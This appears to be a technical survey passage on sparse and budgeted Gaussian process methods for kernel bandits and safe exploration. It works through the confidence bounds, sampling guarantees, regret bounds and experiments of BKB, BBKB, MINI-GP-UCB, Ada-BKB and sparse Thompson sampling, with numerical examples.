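*Uncertainty quantification for sparse spectral variational approximations in Gaussian process regression* studies models with eigenfunction-based inducing variables. It proves that the credible sets cover every true function at least as smooth as the prior, regardless of the number of inducing variables. Coverage holds because the approximate variance keeps the full prior variance of every eigenfunction that the model leaves out. With few inducing variables, the mean misses more of the true function, but the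 credible set is correspondingly larger. Using too few therefore makes the estimate converge too slowly, but it does not make the set too small. If the prior is smoother than the true function, coverage may be poor.

These credible sets contain whole functions and measure distance as an average over the input space. A function that is wrong by 1 on one hundredth of the space is only 0.1 from the true function by this measure. A certificate at one of those inputs could be false even though the set contains the true function.

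Travis and Ray (2023), in *Pointwise uncertainty quantification for sparse variational Gaussian process regression*, prove results for individual inputs. Their prior is a rescaled Brownian motion on the interval from 0 to 1, the inputs are evenly spaced, and the inducing variables are sums of the function values at the observed inputs, weighted by the leading eigenvectors of K. A function has smoothness α if its change between two inputs is at most proportional to their distance to the power α. With true smoothness α and prior smoothness s, both at most 1, their results need m to grow faster than n to the power

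(2 + α) / ((1 + 2s)(1 + α)).

For α = 1 and s = 1/2, this power is 3/4, so 10,000 observations require more than about 1,000 inducing variables, up to a constant.

If the true function is smoother than the prior, the coverage converges to a value strictly between the nominal level and 1, so the intervals are somewhat too wide. Otherwise coverage can be arbitrarily bad, because a prior that is too smooth biases the mean towards a flatter curve, and the standard deviation shrinks faster than this bias. The exact GP also has this problem, and adding inducing variables does not remove it.

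In this model, the approximation tends to improve coverage. Travis and Ray show that the approximation increases the posterior variance and reduces the random fluctuation of the mean. As long as the bias it adds is small compared with the exact posterior's bias, coverage is asymptotically at least that of the exact GP. This can happen even when the KL divergence between the two posteriors does not vanish, so someone using the divergence as a criterion can reject a model whose intervals are adequate.

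They also criticise enlarged intervals like those of Vakili and colleagues as very conservative, because ordinary credible intervals already cover well. This objection is fair when reporting the uncertainty of one prediction, but a safe learner with 10,000 candidates needs all its lower bounds to hold simultaneously after a finite number of measurements. Under a pointwise guarantee of 95 per cent, 500 of the 10,000 intervals could be wrong on average. The coverage theorems also assume fixed data and take the smoothness of the prior as given.

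### Adding the uncertainty due to limited computation

Travis and Ray's intervals are conservative partly because their model discards information but never treats a guess as an observation. Its predictions are exactly those of a learner given only m weighted sums of the measurements, with the eigenvectors as weights. Wenger and colleagues' computation-aware GPs use the same principle with weights that take less computation to find.

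Let U be an n × m matrix whose columns hold the weights, so that the learner conditions on Uᵀy instead of y. With G = U(Uᵀ(K + λI)U)⁻¹Uᵀ, the mean is kₙ(x)ᵀGy and the combined variance is

k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀGkₙ(x) = σ²(x) + kₙ(x)ᵀ((K + λI)⁻¹ − G)kₙ(x).

The first term on the right is the exact posterior variance, which remains because the learner has limited data. The second term is the uncertainty due to limited computation, which is never negative and reaches zero when the weighted sums contain all the information in the data. A learner can compute the total without computing either term separately.

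In the example with observations at 0 and 1, suppose the learner uses only the sum of the two measured values. The combined standard deviation is 0.49 at both inputs, compared with 0.29 for the exact GP and 0.26 and 0.81 for DTC. Unlike DTC's variance, the combined variance is at least as large as the exact GP's everywhere, because the sum does not determine how the total divides between the two inputs.

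This is a comparison with the exact variance, and a safety certificate also needs a statement about f. For fixed data, the argument behind the interval theorem provides one. The combined variance equals the squared worst-case error of noise-free prediction over functions of norm 1, plus λ times the squared length of the weight vector Gkₙ(x). No projection of f is involved, so ζ does not appear, and the interval holds at any single input with

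β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(1/δ)),

the same width as for the exact GP. The approximation makes σ̃ larger and leaves β alone. The weights in U must not depend on the noise, which excludes weights tuned to fit the observed values.

With adaptively chosen data, the combined variance is still at least as large as the exact variance, but this does not guarantee a valid interval, because the exact confidence bound is centred on the exact mean and the computation-aware mean differs from it. The two means differ by at most the square root of the computational variance times a factor that depends on y and can grow like √n. If the computational variance is much smaller than 1/n, the exact bound holds almost unchanged around the computation-aware mean. If it is larger, the interval can miss f even when it is wider than the exact one, because its centre has shifted.

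### Comparison of the guarantees

| Guarantee | Where the interval holds | Data | Computable or asymptotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, bounded in advance | all inputs at once, through the exact bound | inputs from a fixed distribution | explicit number of points in one dimension, growth rates otherwise |
| KL divergence, computed from the data | all inputs at once, through the exact bound | fixed or adaptively chosen | computable in n·m² operations |
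| Direct interval theorem | one input, or a finite list with a larger β | fixed | computable, with t in place of ζ |
| Credible sets with eigenfunction variables | on average over the input space | fixed | asymptotic |
| Credible intervals with a Brownian-motion prior | one input | fixed, evenly spaced | asymptotic |
| Computation-aware intervals | one input, or a finite list with a larger β | fixed; the variance comparison also holds for adaptively chosen data | computable |

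## The budgeted kernel bandit algorithm, step by step

The budgeted kernel bandit algorithm (BKB) by Calandriello and colleagues has a confidence bound that holds for adaptively chosen data, even when the approximation is fairly coarse. The only other guarantee for inducing-point models that covers such data is the KL divergence computed from the data, which is rarely small enough to use. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several candidates, observes a noisy reward, and tries to keep its regret low. BKB is an approximate version of GP-UCB and has no safety rule, but its proof matters for safe exploration because it covers a learner whose approximate model influences which data it collects next.

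### One round of BKB

BKB starts by trying a random candidate, which becomes the only inducing point. Every later round has four steps:

1. Compute the approximate mean μ̃ and the DTC standard deviation σ̃ of every candidate, using the current inducing points.
2. Try the candidate with the highest upper bound μ̃ + βσ̃ and record the measured value.
3. Go through all inputs tried so far, including repeats and the newest one. Keep each as an inducing point with probability q̄·σ̃²(x)/λ, or with certainty if this number is above 1.
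4. Replace the old inducing set with the new one.

The ratio σ̃²(x)/λ estimates the input's ridge leverage score, and the sampling parameter q̄ controls how many points BKB keeps. Step 3 reuses the standard deviations from step 1, so it adds almost no computation. Calandriello and colleagues divide every variance by λ, so their posterior variance equals the leverage score. The formulas below use the undivided σ̃ and rescale β to match.

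BKB draws inducing points only from inputs it has already evaluated. It evaluates poor candidates less often as the run goes on, so the inducing points concentrate where the rewards are high.

Step 3 needs the DTC variance as much as step 1 does. With the subset-of-regressors variance, an input far from all inducing points would have an estimated score near zero and almost no chance of entering the next set, so it could remain badly represented indefinitely. DTC adds the residual variance, which gives such an input a high score and therefore a good chance of being included.

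With A candidates and m inducing points, round t takes on the order of (A + min(t, A))·m² operations. For 10,000 candidates, 10,000 rounds and m = 200, the run takes about 6 × 10¹² operations, compared with 3 × 10¹⁵ for the exact algorithm. Whether m can be as small as 200 depends on q̄.

### What the sampling guarantees

The first theorem concerns the variance and the size of the inducing set. Choose an accuracy ε between 0 and 1 and let α = (1 + ε)/(1 − ε). If

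q̄ ≥ 6α ln(4T/δ)/ε²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, in all T rounds and at every input x,

σ²(x)/α ≤ σ̃²(x) ≤ α σ²(x) and m ≤ 3(1 + κ²/λ) α q̄ d_eff,

where κ² is the largest value of k(x, x) and d_eff is the effective dimension of the inputs tried so far. With ε = 1/2, α is 3, so the approximate standard deviation is between 0.58 and 1.73 times the exact one. This rules out severe variance starvation, including at inputs the learner has never tried.

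The size limit follows from the sampling rule. The expected number of inducing points is at most q̄ times the sum of the estimated scores, and the sum of the exact scores is d_eff. The factor α allows for errors in the estimates. The factor 1 + κ²/λ arises because BKB uses scores from before the latest measurement, and one measurement can reduce a variance by at most this factor. The factor 3 allows for random draws that select more points than expected.

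The user does not have to choose m in advance. The inducing set grows with d_eff as the learner explores new directions, and stays small if the learner settles on a few good candidates.

### When the set becomes sparse

The theorem's constants are large. For ε = 1/2, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, it requires q̄ ≥ 72 ln(80,000) ≈ 813. With q̄ = 813, BKB keeps every input whose estimated score is above 1/813, or about 0.0012. With an effective dimension of 20, the scores of 1,000 inputs average 0.02, about 16 times this threshold. Unless the scores are very uneven, BKB keeps every input it has tried, so its model is in effect the exact GP.

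Sparsity begins when the average score, 20/T, falls below 1/q̄. Because q̄ grows with ln T, this happens only at about T = 20,600 if the scores are equal. The set then grows slowly, from about 23,000 expected inducing points for a run of 100,000 rounds to 26,000 for a run of a million. With κ² = λ = 1, the theorem's upper bound on m is 18 times these expected numbers, and it falls below the number of rounds only at about T = 450,000.

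Changing ε from 1/2 hardly reduces the required q̄. The smallest q̄, at ε ≈ 0.62, is 8 per cent lower, but that choice of ε raises α from 3 to 4.2.

Until its approximation becomes sparse, BKB does at least as much work as exact GP-UCB, because it rebuilds its matrices in every round. In runs of a few thousand rounds, a user can therefore have the theorem's guarantee or the reduced computation, but usually not both.

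### Why new random draws in every round matter

Earlier results on leverage score sampling assume that the list of points does not depend on the samples drawn from it. BKB violates this assumption because the inducing set determines σ̃, which determines both the next input and the probability that each old input stays in the set. One bad draw could therefore lead to poor choices of input and wrong sampling probabilities, which would make the next draw worse.

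BKB avoids this by drawing a new set from scratch in every round. Given the earlier rounds, the list of tried inputs and the probabilities are fixed and the new draws are independent, so each round on its own is an ordinary problem of sampling from a fixed list.

In that problem, a set is ε-accurate if the kept inputs, with each one weighted by 1/pᵢ, stand in well for all of them. For every function g in the RKHS,

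|Σ_kept g(xᵢ)²/pᵢ − Σ_all g(xᵢ)²| ≤ ε (Σ_all g(xᵢ)² + λ‖g‖²),

where pᵢ is the probability of keeping xᵢ. The weights appear only in the proof, because the model depends on the subspace that the kept bumps span and not on their weights.

The leverage score of xᵢ is the largest share that g(xᵢ)² can have in the total in brackets on the right, for any g. An input with a high score can dominate the sum for some function, so losing it would be costly, whereas one with a low score never matters much. If pᵢ is q̄ times a score that is correct within a factor α, no single input can change the weighted sum by more than a share α/q̄ of that total. A concentration inequality for random matrices then limits the probability that the new set is inaccurate to

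4t exp(−q̄ε²/(2α(1 + ε/3))).

This step needs scores that are correct to within a factor of α, which they are if the previous set was accurate. The proof therefore works by induction. The first inaccurate set in a run must follow an accurate one, so the probability that it occurs in any given round is at most the bound above. Adding up these bounds over all rounds limits the probability that any set is inaccurate.

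The same sum shows that the published condition on q̄ is stricter than necessary. For T = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1/2, q̄ ≈ 490 brings the total below 5 per cent. With an effective dimension of 20, sparsity then starts after about 12,600 rounds instead of about 20,600.

### The projected confidence ellipsoid

An accurate variance is not enough, because the interval must also allow for errors in the approximate mean. The exact confidence bound can be stated as a set of plausible functions. It contains every g that satisfies

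Σ (g(xᵢ) − μ(xᵢ))² + λ‖g − μ‖² ≤ λβ².

This set is an ellipsoid in the RKHS, and the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) is the range of values that its members take at x.

BKB replaces μ with μ̃ throughout this set, and in the first sum it replaces g with the projection of g onto the subspace spanned by the inducing points. The second term keeps the full norm of g − μ̃, including the part outside the subspace. That part produces the residual variance in σ̃, so the DTC formula follows directly from the geometry. Calandriello and colleagues note that practitioners had previously used the formula as a heuristic.

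The proof must show that the true function f lies in this ellipsoid. Three effects push f away from its centre, and β has to cover all of them:

- **Regularisation.** As in the exact bound, this contributes at most B.
- **Projection.** As in the interval theorem by Vakili and colleagues, measuring f instead of its projection contributes at most B√(ζ/λ), where ζ is the largest eigenvalue of K − Q. For an ε-accurate set, ζ is at most λ/(1 − ε), so the contribution is at most B/√(1 − ε), or 1.41B for ε = 1/2.
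- **Noise.** The errors in the measurements shift the estimate by an amount that depends on the inducing points.

The noise is hard to handle because the self-normalised inequality behind the exact bound requires each input's feature vector to be fixed before the learner sees the noise in that measurement. BKB's feature vectors are projections onto the current subspace, which depends on inputs and random draws from much later rounds than the measurement. When the inducing set changes, the features of every old measurement change.

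BKB's proof first removes the projection. Write η for the vector of noise values. The size of the noise in BKB's ellipsoid is the left side of

ηᵀQ(Q + λI)⁻¹η ≤ ηᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹η.

The inequality holds for every η because a projection can only shrink the kernel matrix. The right side doesn't involve the inducing points, so the exact self-normalised inequality applies to it. The noise step is therefore valid for any inducing set, even one chosen by looking at the measured values.

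With the sharpest version of the noise term, the three contributions give

|f(x) − μ̃(x)| ≤ (B + B√(ζ/λ) + (R/√λ)√(2 ln(1/δ) + ln det(I + K/λ))) σ̃(x)

at every input and in every round. Apart from the approximate μ̃ and σ̃, this differs from the exact bound only by the term B√(ζ/λ). The inequality limits f from below as well as from above, as a safety certificate requires.

### BKB's β compared with the exact one

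The determinant takes too much computation for BKB, so the published algorithm uses an upper limit based on the estimated leverage scores. Its confidence width is

β = (1 + 1/√(1 − ε)) B + (2R/√λ) √(α ln(κ²t) · d̃ + ln(1/δ)),

where d̃ is the sum of the estimated scores of all inputs tried so far. BKB has already computed these scores. If B is unknown, Calandriello and colleagues suggest starting with a guess and doubling it when necessary, which a low-regret learner can afford better than a safe one.

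Suppose a learner has measured 20 unrelated candidates 50 times each, with λ = R = κ² = 1, B = 2, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1/2. The effective dimension is 19.6 and the log determinant is 78.6.

| Confidence width | Bias | Noise | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | 2.0 | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| BKB's proof, with the determinant | 4.8 | 9.2 | 14.0 |
| BKB as published | 4.8 | 40.5 | 45.3 |

The published β is four times the exact one, mostly because its formula replaces the log determinant, 78.6 in this example, with 2α ln(κ²t)·d̃, which is 813. The approximation itself accounts for only a small part of the difference. The substitute from the KL approach, ln det(I + Q/λ) + t/λ, is much tighter here. For an accurate set with ε = 1/2, it exceeds the true log determinant by at most 2·d_eff, which would keep β below 16.

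The theorem's stated probability is also slightly too high. It gives the confidence bound a failure probability of δ, but the guarantees for the sampling and the noise can each fail with probability δ. The proof as written therefore supports a probability of 1 − 2δ, and a user can recover 1 − δ by halving δ.

### From the confidence bound to regret

The second theorem limits the regret. If the confidence bound holds, the best candidate's value is at most its upper bound, which is at most the upper bound of the candidate x that BKB tries. The true value of x is at least its lower bound, so the regret in one round is at most the length of the interval for x, 2βσ̃(x).

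To add up these lengths, the proof first uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits the sum of T standard deviations to √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. It then replaces each approximate variance with α times the exact one. The exact variances, divided by λ, have a sum that is at most the log determinant. The result is

regret ≤ 2(2α)^(3/2) √T (R·d_eff ln(κ²T) + B√(λ·d_eff ln(κ²T)) + R ln(1/δ)).

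For ε = 1/2, Calandriello and colleagues describe this as only 3 ln T times the bound for exact GP-UCB. The bound is numerically very loose. With d_eff = 20, B = 2 and λ = R = κ² = 1, it is about 150,000 after 1,000 rounds, but the regret can't exceed 4,000 because rewards lie between −2 and 2. If the effective dimension stayed at 20, the bound would fall below the maximum possible regret only after nearly seven million rounds. The theorem is useful for its growth rate, which shows that the average regret per round tends to zero.

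### Why constant accuracy is enough

BKB uses the same ε throughout the run, so its approximation does not need to improve as T grows. This is surprising because a constant error per round normally adds up to regret proportional to T.

*No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) defines the usual kind of constant error. A model class is uniformly misspecified by u if some function in it is within u of the true reward function at every input. For a GP bandit with a linear kernel in d dimensions, *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) quotes a regret bound by Bogunovic and Krause of order d√T + u√d·T. With d = 20 and u = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term exceeds the first after 200,000 rounds. To prevent this, u would have to shrink as T grows.

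The error in BKB's mean is different because its bound, βσ̃(x), depends on the input. The error can be large where the learner has little data, and μ̃ may never come close to the exact mean there, but the error must be small where the learner has measured often. After 100 measurements of one candidate with λ = 1, the exact standard deviation is at most 0.10, and BKB's is at most 0.17. The approximation multiplies the length of each interval by a constant but doesn't stop it from shrinking.

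When the model overrates a poor candidate, trying it corrects both the estimate and the approximation. Each trial adds another copy of the candidate to the list from which BKB draws its inducing points, and once a copy is drawn, the model represents the candidate exactly. Quadrature features instead achieve low regret with an approximation that is accurate everywhere from the start.

### How a fixed set of features can fail

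An algorithm that fixes its features before the run has no such correction. Suppose the inducing points leave a residual variance of r at some candidate, and the algorithm measures that candidate n times. These measurements alone make ζ at least n·r, so the projection term B√(ζ/λ) in the confidence bound grows at least as fast as √n. With r = 0.01, λ = 1 and B = 2, the term is at least 20 after 10,000 measurements. The regret bound multiplies β by √T, so if β grows like √T, the bound grows like T. If the algorithm keeps β small instead, its confidence intervals may not contain the true values.

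Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, prove that this failure is more than a weakness of the bound. If an algorithm's regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, whenever the rewards are exactly linear in d features, then there is a problem where only one candidate deviates from the linear model and the algorithm's regret is proportional to T.

The argument starts with an exactly linear problem that has about √T candidates, one of them clearly better than the rest. For example, with 10,000 rounds and 100 inferior candidates, if the algorithm tries inferior candidates 200 times in total on average, at least one of them gets no more than two tries on average. If that candidate's reward is then raised until it is the best, the algorithm can detect the change only by trying the candidate, which it hardly ever does. So with a probability that does not shrink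 with T, it keeps choosing the former best candidate and loses a constant amount in nearly every round.

The algorithm neglects that candidate because the linear model predicts a low reward for it. The other candidates have already determined the feature weights used in that prediction, so trying this one seems unnecessary. Without this inference, an algorithm would have to try every candidate often enough to judge it separately.

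Ghosh and colleagues also show that OFUL, the linear counterpart of GP-UCB, can fail with only two candidates. In a problem of the kind they use, the candidates have a single feature with values 1 and 2, and their true rewards are −0.5 and −0.2. The model predicts rewards of θ and 2θ. Measurements of either candidate suggest that θ is negative, so more data make the algorithm more confident that it is. With a negative θ, the model predicts a higher reward for the first candidate, which is actually the worse one. Once the algorithm is confident that θ is negative, it chooses this candidate forever and loses 0.3 per round, or about 3,000 over 10,000 rounds.

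These are worst cases, so they do not show that every fixed set of features leads to linear regret. Ghosh and colleagues point out that OFUL keeps its usual rate when the deviation from linearity is small enough. But the user would need to know in advance that the features are good enough for the inputs the algorithm will try. Calandriello and colleagues describe two earlier algorithms for linear bandits with this limitation. CBRAP randomly projects the features onto a smaller space, whose dimension must grow in proportion to T to avoid linear regret. SOFUL keeps a fixed number of the most important directions, and its regret can also become linear if the discarded directions matter too much. BKB avoids the problem by adding inducing points as the effective dimension rises.

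### The open question of incremental sets

Redrawing the set requires BKB to store every distinct input it has tried and go through all of them in each round. An incremental version would instead update the existing set by adding the newest input with its own probability p and keeping each current inducing point with probability equal to its new p divided by its old p. Inputs that had left the set would never return. For example, an input whose p fell from 0.8 to 0.4 would stay with probability 1/2, so its overall chance of being in the set would be 0.4, the same as under a full redraw.

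This method works for a data stream that arrives independently of the set. Calandriello and colleagues left open whether it stays accurate when the learner chooses the inputs. In the incremental version, the current set depends on random draws from earlier rounds, and those draws also influenced which inputs the learner tried. Given the history, the set is no longer a new independent sample from a fixed list, so the induction above fails. For example, if an important input drops out of the set by chance, the learner may choose different inputs afterwards, and these choices affect how much the missing input matters.

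They expected the incremental version to save a limited amount of computation, because computing every candidate's variance would still take up most of the running time.

### What the experiments tested

The original paper has no regret experiments. It illustrates the variance with one function f drawn from a GP on the interval from 0 to 1. The model received 6, 63 and then 215 measurements at random positions in the left half of the interval, and plots show f and μ̃ ± 3σ̃ over the whole interval. BKB did not choose these inputs, so the illustration does not test it on adaptively chosen data.

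The first published comparison came a year later, when Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues (2020) tested BKB against exact GP-UCB and a new batched successor, BBKB, in *Near-linear Time Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Batching and Resparsification*. They used two regression datasets, Abalone (4,177 candidates) and Cadata (20,640 candidates), each with eight input variables. They rescaled the target values to between 0 and 1, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and ran each algorithm ten times for 10,000 rounds. They measured regret relative to a learner that picks candidates at random. BBKB had the lowest regret on both datasets and took a fraction of the time of the other algorithms, including BKB. They suggest that BBKB's tighter β contributes to its much better regret.

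The main text says that all algorithms used the parameters suggested by theory, but the appendix gives values that do not satisfy the theorems:

- **Sampling parameter.** They set q̄ = 2. With δ = 1/T, as in the experiments, T = 10,000 and ε = 1/2, the theorem requires at least 1,426.
- **Norm bound.** They set B = 1. The largest reward is 1, and under a Gaussian kernel with k(x, x) = 1, a function that reaches 1 has a norm of at least 1. Its norm is exactly 1 only if the function is a single kernel bump centred on the best candidate, which real data are very unlikely to match.
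- **Kernel bandwidth.** They gave each algorithm the bandwidth with which it performed best. On Abalone this was 17.5 for BKB and 5 for exact GP-UCB, so the two algorithms did not even use the same kernel.

With q̄ = 2, the expected number of inducing points is at most about twice the effective dimension, which explains why the sparse algorithms ran so fast. The experiments show that a much smaller inducing set than the theorem requires can work well on real data. They do not test the version of the algorithm that the theorem covers, and they measure only regret and running time, not how often the intervals contained f.

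A small q̄ can also fail. In the earlier example, 20 unrelated candidates are each measured 50 times. Every measurement has a leverage score of 1/51, so with q̄ = 2, BKB keeps each one with probability 2/51. The chance that it drops all 50 measurements of a given candidate is 13.5 per cent. The model then gives that candidate a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as if it had never been measured. Such candidates have upper bounds so high that the learner tries one of them next, however poor its earlier results were.

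The candidate returns to the inducing set in the following round, because its estimated score is then 1. But other candidates drop out meanwhile, and more data do not make this less frequent, since the chance of losing all n copies of a candidate stays close to e⁻² for any large n. The learner would keep returning to poor candidates, and its regret would grow in proportion to T. The theorem requires a q̄ that grows with ln T, which makes the chance of losing every copy negligible. Under a smooth kernel, neighbouring inputs can compensate for a missing one, which probably explains why q̄ = 2 was enough on Abalone and Cadata.

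## Faster and sharper budgeted algorithms

BKB redraws its inducing points in every round and waits for each measurement before it picks the next input. It also needs a finite list of candidates, and its regret bound of order γ√T is higher than the best achievable rate. Later algorithms each remove one or two of these limitations. A safe learner can use them only if a confidence bound like BKB's still holds in every round.

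### Redrawing the inducing points less often

BBKB, the batched successor of BKB, keeps the inducing points and the posterior mean fixed for a batch of rounds and updates only the standard deviation, which does not depend on the measured values. In each round it picks the input with the highest upper bound. Each pick lowers the standard deviation around it, so later picks tend to go elsewhere. At the end of the batch, the learner measures all the chosen inputs in parallel, redraws the inducing points and updates the mean.

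A batch continues as long as

1 + Σ σ̃₀²(xₛ)/λ ≤ C,

where the sum covers the inputs picked so far in the batch, σ̃₀ is the approximate standard deviation at its start, and C is a limit above 1 that the user chooses. Calandriello and colleagues print the rule without the square, but their other results show that the terms are variances.

The rule limits how far any variance can fall. The approximate variance depends on the inverse of a matrix that equals G = ΦᵀΦ + λI at the start of the batch. Each pick adds φ(xₛ)φ(xₛ)ᵀ to this matrix, so it can grow in any direction by at most a factor of 1 + Σ φ(xₛ)ᵀG⁻¹φ(xₛ). Each term in the sum is at most σ̃₀²(xₛ)/λ. Under the rule, therefore, no approximate variance falls by more than a factor of C during the batch, and no standard deviation by more than √C. This holds for any fixed set of inducing points, even a poor one.

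BBKB's interval at the start of a batch is valid for the same reasons as BKB's. During the batch, BBKB multiplies β by C, which keeps the interval at least as wide as it was at the start. The bound therefore holds in every round, but a safe learner could not certify any new inputs until the batch ends.

GP-BUCB, an earlier batched version of exact GP-UCB, uses the product of the factors 1 + σ²/λ instead of the sum, so its batches end sooner. If the candidates are unrelated and each has a leverage score of 0.01, the product exceeds 2 at the 70th pick and the sum only at the 101st. Batches are short at first because leverage scores are high, and they lengthen as the model's uncertainty falls. The total number of batches is at most proportional to the effective dimension.

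Most of BBKB's saving comes from redrawing the inducing points once per batch instead of once per round. Within a batch, upper bounds can only decrease, so BBKB recomputes only those that might still be the highest. The proven running time is of order T·A·d_eff² for A candidates, because in the worst case every candidate needs an update.

BBKB also has a smaller β than BKB because its noise term sums ln(1 + 3σ̃²/λ) over the measurements, which avoids one of the loose steps in BKB's formula. In the earlier example of 20 unrelated candidates measured 50 times each, this reduces β from 45.3 to about 33 if the approximate variances are accurate and every batch has one input. Longer batches multiply β by C. The regret bound is still loose, at 55C³ times the bound for exact GP-UCB, or 440 times for C = 2.

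Calandriello and colleagues also tested BBKB on NAS-bench-101, a collection of neural network designs with stored training results. The task had 12,416 candidates in 19 dimensions, and the algorithms started with 2,000 random designs already evaluated. Building the first set of inducing points from these took 2.5 seconds. BBKB had much lower cumulative regret than regularised evolution, a genetic algorithm that had done best in the original benchmark. The best designs found by the two algorithms were about equally good. Without the 2,000 initial evaluations, BBKB performed better and regularised evolution performed worse. Calandriello and colleagues do not establish why, but suggest that random initial data may make the function harder to approximate, or may increase β without reducing uncertainty near the best designs.

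They also tried a stopping rule that tracks each candidate separately and counts a measurement only to the extent that it relates to that candidate. This takes more computation but allows larger batches. When they included the time to train the networks, the larger batches saved more time than the extra computation added.

### Measuring a few inputs many times

An exact GP is fast to compute if the learner has measured only a few distinct inputs, however many times it has measured each. Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Gaussian Process Optimization by Evaluating a Few Unique Candidates Multiple Times*, build an algorithm on this fact. Suppose there are h distinct inputs, let Kₕ be their kernel matrix, let N be the diagonal matrix that holds the number of measurements of each, and let ȳ be the vector of average measured values. The exact posterior is then

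μ(x) = kₕ(x)ᵀ (Kₕ + λN⁻¹)⁻¹ ȳ

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₕ(x)ᵀ (Kₕ + λN⁻¹)⁻¹ kₕ(x)

The published formula uses sums of the measured values where the identity requires their averages, ȳ. With 20 candidates measured 50 times each, the program inverts a 20 × 20 matrix instead of a 1,000 × 1,000 one and gets exactly the same result.

To keep h small, the algorithm measures each chosen input several times before choosing another. The number of repeats is (C² − 1)λ/σ²(x), rounded down, so the standard deviation at x falls by at most a factor of C. If σ²(x) = λ = 1 and C = 2, the first visit takes 3 measurements, the second takes 12 because σ² has fallen to 1/4, and the third takes 48. Seven visits are enough to exceed 10,000 measurements of the same input. When the noise is low, the formula can give less than one, and a program then has to take a single measurement.

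The method switches between inputs at most on the order of γ·C²/(C² − 1) times, and its regret bound is C times that of the original algorithm. The GP-UCB version, MINI-GP-UCB, takes on the order of T + A·γ³ + γ⁴ operations. With 10,000 candidates, 10,000 rounds, and both h and the number of inducing points equal to 200, it takes about 8 × 10¹⁰ operations, compared with 4 × 10¹² for BBKB in the worst case.

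MINI-GP-UCB is attractive for safe exploration because its posterior is exact. The exact confidence bound therefore applies, with an exact determinant that the program can compute from an h × h matrix. In the example with 20 candidates, this makes β 11.2 rather than 33 or 45.3. The algorithm also uses no random inducing points, which could add to the failure probability.

The method requires that the learner can repeat a measurement without changing the outcome. Calandriello and colleagues note that repeated medical tests on one patient violate this condition. Repeating a measurement also helps little when there is almost no noise.

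On the same 12,416 network designs, averaged over 40 runs, MINI-GP-UCB and a version based on expected improvement had about the same regret as BBKB and finished sooner, though by less than the theory suggests. BBKB also concentrates on a few distinct candidates, although its rules do not enforce this, and it seldom needs to update all its upper bounds.

### Splitting a continuous domain into cells

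The algorithms above compare candidates on a finite list. For a continuous domain, Rando, Carratino and colleagues (2021), in *Ada-BKB*, combine BKB with a tree of cells that becomes finer where the function may be high. For each cell, the norm bound B gives a limit V on how much f can vary inside it. With a squared-exponential kernel of lengthscale 1 and B = 2, V is at most 0.25 for an interval of length 1/8. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

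1. Give each cell a score, which is BKB's upper bound at the cell's centre plus V. If the parent cell implies a lower score, use that instead.
2. Select the cell with the highest score.
3. If βσ̃ at its centre is at most V, split the cell into equal parts along its longest side. Otherwise, measure f at the centre and update the model.
4. Discard every cell whose highest possible value is below the best lower bound found so far.

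The third step compares two sources of uncertainty, the value at the cell's centre and the variation within the cell. While the first is larger, another measurement helps more than a finer grid. In the example with V = 0.25, β = 5 and λ = 0.1, the learner splits the interval once σ̃ is at most 0.05. This takes 40 measurements at the centre if there are no data from neighbouring cells.

Ada-BKB takes on the order of T²·d_eff² operations, whereas Rando and colleagues give T⁴ for GP-UCB on the same kind of problem. A safe learner could also use the cells to certify infinitely many inputs with one check, because every input in a cell is safe if the lower bound at the cell's centre exceeds the safety threshold by at least V.

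### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores by drawing a random function from the posterior in each round and trying the input where that function is highest. Different draws have different maxima, so the method easily produces large, varied batches. Drawing exact function values jointly at N inputs takes on the order of N³ operations, which is slow when N is large, even with little data.

With Fourier features, the learner can instead draw a random weight for each feature, and these weights determine the sampled function everywhere. Mutný and Krause did this with quadrature features and proved a regret bound of order γ√T for the squared-exponential kernel. According to Calandriello and colleagues, the method's running time is of order T·A·2^d·d_eff².

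The approximation error of quadrature features is small but does not shrink as data accumulate. *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* gives a confidence bound for these features that adds a term of order B√ε·t² to βσ̃(x), where ε is the largest kernel error. If the constant in this term is 1, keeping it below 0.01 for 10,000 rounds with B = 2 requires ε ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻²¹. In one dimension with lengthscale 0.5, 23 frequencies achieve this in exact arithmetic, but this ε is far below the rounding error of double precision.

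Vakili, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Thompson Sampling using Sparse Gaussian Process Models*, use inducing points to avoid the variance starvation of Fourier features. They draw a function from the prior with M features, then correct it with kernel functions centred at m inducing points so that it agrees with the sparse posterior. The features only have to represent the prior, which does not become more complicated as data arrive. Evaluating one draw at N inputs takes on the order of (M + m)·N operations.

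Their analysis applies to any approximate posterior that meets two conditions. The approximate mean must be within c exact standard deviations of the exact mean, and σ(x) must be at most a(σ̃(x) + ε) for constants a and ε, with a similar limit in the other direction. The exact confidence bound with width β then implies

|f(x) − μ̃(x)| ≤ a(β + c)(σ̃(x) + ε).

The constants a and c only widen the interval by a fixed factor, but ε leaves an error that more data cannot remove. With a(β + c) = 10 and ε = 0.01, the interval always extends at least 0.1 on either side, and over 10,000 rounds an error of 0.1 per round can add up to a regret of 1,000. M must therefore be large enough to make ε negligible over the whole run. Then, with one measurement per round, the regret is of order γ√T, the same as for exact Thompson sampling.

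Vakili and colleagues show that the conditions hold by using the bounds on the KL divergence described earlier. For eigenfunction features, they bound each discarded eigenfunction by its largest value anywhere, so the result does not depend on where the learner measures. But their bound on the divergence is the same size as the average-case bound, so a safe learner would still have to compute a bound from its own data. For Matérn kernels, this approach also needs many more inducing points than BKB.

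The algorithm in the experiments differs from the one in the theorems. It draws the prior from 1,000 random Fourier features, keeps m fixed, and does not enlarge the spread of the samples, although the proof requires this. On two noisy test functions in four and six dimensions, it made 5,000 evaluations in 50 batches of 100. Exact GP methods became too slow after about 750 evaluations, and the sparse method reached a lower final regret. Placing the inducing points by k-means worked better than greedy variance selection, although only the greedy rule is close to the method in the theorems.

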